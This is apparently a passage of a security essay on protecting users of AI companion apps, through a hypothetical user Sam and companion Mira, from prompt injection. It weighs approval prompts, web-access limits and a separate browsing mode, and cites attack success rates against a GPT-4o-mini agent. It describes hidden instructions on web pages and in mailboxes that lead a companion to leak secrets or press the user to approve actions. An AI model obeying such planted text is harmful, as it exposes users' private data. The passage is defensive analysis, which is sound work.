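Some of these measures barely affect users. Sam would not notice if the app kept the history on the server, left access keys out of the prompt or gave staff less access to the logs. A small developer should start with these, since they also protect against ordinary hacking and prying staff.

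Approval requests are harder to justify in a companion app than in an office assistant. An office worker expects to check an email before it goes out, but a permission box in the middle of a conversation about a panic attack interrupts the support Sam came for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that reviewing an action is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder by voice. A voice companion would have to read the whole message aloud, and the user still wouldn't hear any invisible characters in it.

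People also approve requests out of habit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn about tired or overloaded users, Meta about users who confirm blindly, and OpenAI about frequent warnings that train people to click through. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. None of these sources measures how often people approve harmful requests, and users might approve one more readily if it seems to come from a companion they trust. The app should therefore ask rarely, and only about actions that are hard to undo. Sharing a link already shows that Sam wants Mira to read the page, so asking Sam to confirm would add little.

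The limits on web access remove features that help sell companion apps. The redesigned Mira can't look something up on her own initiative, follow a recipe's link to a video or show Sam a picture of the finished dish. Replika and Nomi both advertise internet features, and a developer who dropped them could lose customers to an app that kept them. OpenAI faced a similar choice with Lockdown Mode and made it optional. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes the mode as "not necessary for most users".

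An optional setting protects only people who know they need it, and Sam can't judge the risk posed by a hidden line on a page. A better compromise would be a separate browsing mode for Mira, with images and live links but without memories, saved chats or a mailbox. Sam could look at recipes with Mira there, then return to the private chat to ask about the allergy. The private chat would keep the strict limits for everyone. Switching between the two would feel less natural than a single conversation, but an injection in browsing mode could expose little private information.

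### What users can do

Sam can reduce the risk a little by choosing what to connect. Sesame, for example, lets users disconnect Gmail and Google Calendar at any time, and its Incognito Mode keeps a conversation out of memory. If Sam never connects a mailbox, the app can't read a stranger's instructions in it or use it to send out Sam's secrets.

Precise requests also make attacks less likely to succeed. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent worked 87.5% of the time when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions it found, such as a to-do list on a web page, and 43.3% when the user specified the whole task. It is therefore safer for Sam to ask Mira whether a recipe contains peanuts than to tell Mira to do what the page says. But 43.3% is still far too high for the user's wording to be the main defence.

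Sam can also read an address in full before opening it, check health advice elsewhere and look through the memory list now and then. Sam should read an approval box carefully, particularly if Mira has just urged Sam to accept it.

Sam still can't see the hidden line on the recipe page, the stranger's full character definition or how the app labels its history. Nor can Sam secure the developer's server or decide which staff may open the logs. Sesame states that team members may, in rare cases, review conversations for safety, security or product quality, and none of the controls it lists prevents this. Sam's surest remaining protection is to tell Mira less, but that means giving up much of what a companion is for.
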